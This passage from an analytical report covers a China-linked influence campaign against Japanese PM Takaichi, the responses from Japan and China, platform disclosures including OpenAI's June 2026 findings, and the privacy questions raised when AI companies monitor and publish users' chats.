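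Companies have disclosed such operations just before an election without exaggerating them. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six covert networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 592,333 of which had no likes. Readers could see from those figures that the networks had largely failed. OpenAI had equally modest figures for the Takaichi campaign by the end of November.

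### Japan's response

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the Japanese government's main spokesman, said that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy". Accounts disagree on when he said it. The Washington Examiner's *China's all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) places the remark at his regular briefing on Friday, 27 February, two days after OpenAI's publication. The article is a little careless about the case, writing as if the operators had flooded political offices with fake emails, which OpenAI describes only as a suggestion in the user's plan. It also omits the question Kihara was answering, so he may have been talking about the election networks as well, which Nikkei had reported on that week.

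Takaichi's spokesperson gave Reuters a very similar statement, which suggests that the government had agreed on a line. The spokesperson said her office knew of suspicious foreign accounts that had posted about Japan's elections, called them a national security threat, and said that countermeasures "must be urgently prioritized". The spokesperson was responding to the election networks and did not name China.

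According to an earlier article in The Strategist, *Protecting Japan's national security from information operations*, the Japanese government had publicly blamed foreign actors for several cyber attacks but never for an information operation, possibly because such operations are not usually illegal in Japan.

On the same Friday, the LDP approved plans for a stronger intelligence bureau and for compulsory registration of people who act for foreign governments, according to the Washington Examiner. Both proposals predate OpenAI's publication two days earlier. Takaichi's coalition agreement with the Japan Innovation Party, signed on 20 October 2025, had already promised an intelligence bureau and work on a registration law.

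Other Japanese officials had raised the problem even earlier. The National Security Strategy of December 2022, in an extract published by the Ministry of Defense, promised a new government structure to collect and analyse information about foreign disinformation. In July 2025 Digital Minister Masaaki Taira called for stronger measures against AI-assisted interference in elections, possibly including new legislation, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025). OpenAI's findings gave supporters of these plans a new example, but there is no sign that the findings changed the plans.

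On 28 September the government convened an expert panel on intelligence reform. Takaichi told the panel that Japan needed stronger measures against foreign interference and disinformation, and said the government would publish a national intelligence strategy, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Pushes Intelligence Reform As Diet Battle Nears*. At the panel's second meeting, on 26 October, the National Police Agency proposed a register of foreign agents and penalties for malicious interference, and urged the government to legislate quickly, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

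The government published a draft on 18 November. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarising an article in Nikkei, lists three kinds of activity that people would have to report:

- Lobbying politicians and other contact with public officials.
- Spreading information that favours a foreign country, for instance on social media.
- Providing economic benefits, such as donations to a think tank sympathetic to that country.

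These activities would count only if the person's purpose and relationship with a foreign government also met certain conditions, such as acting at that government's request or trying to sway an election in its interest. Agents would have to register online with the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, and reveal their status to the people they approached. The commission could demand reports from them, and local police could carry out inspections. People who failed to register could face prosecution, but the government has not decided on the penalties. It plans to submit a bill to the parliamentary session that opens in January 2027.

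Some experts fear that the system could restrict free speech, journalism and research. The government wants to exempt news reporting and academic work and to issue guidelines for other cases. The social media category still seems the riskiest, because many Japanese people criticise American bases or higher defence spending for their own reasons, and Beijing welcomes that criticism. Much will depend on how the police establish that someone posted at a foreign government's request.

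The law would have done little about the campaign against Takaichi. Operators in a Chinese police office would not register under their real names, and Japanese police could not inspect the office. The law could have affected the Japanese influencers whom the operation supposedly asked for support, if any of them had agreed, but an influencer who thought the request came from an ordinary critic of Takaichi would have had no reason to register.

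The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Tokyo, warned on 23 October in *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026) that the government's messages may fail to reach generative AI. People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, and a chatbot that cannot find the government's account of a dispute may rely on other sources, including Chinese state media. Even a blog post without human readers could then have some influence if an AI model drew on it. There is no evidence that this happened with the posts against Takaichi, and a register of foreign agents would not prevent it.

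### China's response

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning denied the accusation at a news conference on 26 February. She said she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. Her denial is hard to evaluate because a ministry spokeswoman would probably not know what a provincial police office was doing and would be unlikely to admit it if she did. OpenAI had also published very little evidence of the link to the police for her to answer in detail.

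Liu Pengyu, the spokesman at China's embassy in Washington, called FDD's findings groundless. He also told Reuters that China "consistently opposes and combats" the use of fake accounts to manipulate public opinion, and accused its critics of smearing others based on speculation. He did not address the details of FDD's evidence, such as the accounts that X had located in Hong Kong.

Chinese state media later covered a smear accusation against Takaichi herself, over videos defaming her rivals. In July, Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal, criticized for denial* (2026) included her secretary's denial but gave much more space to her critics, among them unnamed internet users who called her conduct "hypocritical and contemptible". The controversy is real and Xinhua quoted Japanese politicians by name, so this was ordinary partisan reporting, very different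 from a fake account.

In August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Media Group, made a weaker charge against Gennai, the Japanese government's generative AI platform for officials. The state-run site China.org.cn carried the story in Spanish under a headline that accused Japan of considering an American AI tool to spread right-wing narratives, *El Gobierno japonés se plantea utilizar una herramienta de IA estadounidense* (2026). The article offers no evidence of such a plan. Yuyuantantian argued that Gennai might absorb Japanese claims about Taiwan, disputed islands and the Second World War, and that officials might then copy its answers into white papers, which other AI models could later treat as reliable sources. It also objected that Gennai uses Claude models from Anthropic, a company it said calls China an adversary nation.

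Some of the facts in the Chinese article are correct. Takaichi told her ministers on 19 December 2025 to make full use of Gennai, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). The agency began a trial with about 180,000 officials in May, and describes it in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) as a way to maintain public services while the population shrinks. The agency also says it is selecting Japanese-built language models to reduce the country's dependence on others, which the Chinese article leaves out.

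An assistant that drafts government documents will tend to repeat the government's positions, and its mistakes could spread into other AI systems. That is a reasonable concern about any government's AI, including China's. It has little to do with covert influence, because readers of a Japanese white paper know who published it. The Japan Institute of International Affairs has the opposite worry, that AI models will draw too little on what Tokyo publishes.

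### What the platforms have disclosed

X has published the most about Chinese accounts since the election, but none of its known releases concerns Takaichi. Nearly three months after OpenAI's June publication, X's safety team announced that it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X added that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, which implies that it removed the accounts in the bot farm, though DiResta finds the announcement vague on this point.

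X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. Some may have posted about Japan, but nobody outside the company can check without a list of the accounts. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the network's activity and found that it had essentially no audience. DiResta complains that some American politicians nevertheless spoke as if all 200,000 accounts had been stirring opposition to data centres.

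The lack of data is a change from earlier practice. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of covert operations, many based on data that platforms had released after removing accounts. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's exchange of information about such networks, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites. The observatory also found that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. DiResta has a personal interest in defending this work, since the observatory closed under political pressure. But the unpublished data would be very useful in the Takaichi case, where most of the accounts reportedly disappeared within days.

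X's withdrawal also makes it less certain that an early warning from OpenAI would have achieved much. But if the user lost almost 200 accounts, as they claimed, the platforms were already removing them without help.

Google owns YouTube and Blogspot, two of the four sites where OpenAI found posts, but it does not appear to have commented on those posts. Its threat intelligence team spoke to Reuters only about Dragonbridge in general, and called it the most prolific pro-Beijing operator the team tracks. Pixiv does not appear to have commented publicly.

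### OpenAI's June 2026 publication

In June, OpenAI reported on two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI does not offer its services there, so the users had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members, who probably worked for a private technology company, posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were making electricity more expensive. ChatGPT wrote comments and drew comic strips for them, but refused the company's request for inflammatory attacks on Teacher Li.

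The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used ChatGPT for cartoons and short comments about American trade and technology policy. The users specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They also requested material in Japanese and other languages, and asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor public opinion online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it for surveillance.

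The plan against Takaichi had also used tariffs and the cost of living, though OpenAI does not connect the users with each other. The June operators also chose existing grievances. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* quotes Ben Nimmo telling reporters about the data centres, "The debate existed already." It also cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, far more people than any of these accounts reached.

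If Chinese operators complain about electricity bills, a technology company or politician can dismiss genuine critics with the same complaint as dupes of Beijing. Japanese opponents of Takaichi's nationalism could face the same treatment. OpenAI called the American debate over data centres legitimate and reported that the posts had found hardly any audience, but it is also one of the companies that need the data centres.

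OpenAI had an even more direct stake in another part of the June findings. A network of probably fake X accounts, which interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, had claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false" and compared them with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare earth companies. The comparison is plausible, but OpenAI was investigating and reporting on a campaign that targeted it.

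### Whether AI companies should read and publicise chats

The Takaichi case became public because OpenAI can examine what people type into ChatGPT. An official who proposes to impersonate foreign residents has a weak claim to confidentiality, but most users are not planning anything of the kind, and many tell a chatbot about their health, marriage or employer. A company cannot find the official without also checking everyone else's conversations, and human reviewers will see some innocent ones. For example, a journalist or dissident who pastes in a leaked police document could look a lot like the officer who wrote it.

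Monitoring has drawbacks, but if OpenAI had never looked at users' chats, this user could have kept using ChatGPT to polish reports about forged documents and fake obituaries, and the targets would have learned nothing from those reports. The strongest argument for monitoring is that it can inform people like Hui Bo, who could see the impostor accounts but had no way of knowing that a police employee was claiming credit for them.

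After closing an account, a company can choose whether to publish what the user typed. OpenAI withheld the user's name and mostly paraphrased the prompts. Even so, it disclosed details that might allow Chinese police to identify their colleague, such as the number of operators in the province and the AI models they had tried. It also described the interrogation of a young woman over a pro-Taiwan tweet, without naming her. More detail would help outsiders test OpenAI's conclusions but would expose more about people like the user and the woman. One possible solution is Twitter's old arrangement, which let selected researchers study data that the company did not always release to the public.

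Anthropic also publishes such cases, and has released 154 pages on the misuse of Claude, according to Japan Today's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams*. Each company decides for itself whose chats to examine, how to interpret them and which cases to make public. The Stanford researchers also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. It is less clear that an AI company with American defence contracts would voluntarily disclose a case like that.

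OpenAI is fairly open about its political interests. Its newsletter on the Takaichi case cited the company's own polling, in which four in five Americans called AI a top national security matter. In the same newsletter, Sasha Baker argued that the advantage in AI will go partly to whoever sets the "norms, guardrails, and accountability" for its use. A story about Chinese police running local models also helps OpenAI because it sells access to models it monitors. DiResta praises the detail in OpenAI's June publication but would prefer independent researchers to examine the data, noting that both OpenAI and X have "skin in the game."

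OpenAI responds that governments, other companies and the public need these findings to recognise similar operations, even those that reach almost nobody. That is a good reason to publish, but neither the newsletter nor the June publication discusses the privacy of ordinary users.

A Chinese dissident who needs more privacy can run an open-weight model, but so can the police who are looking for the dissident.
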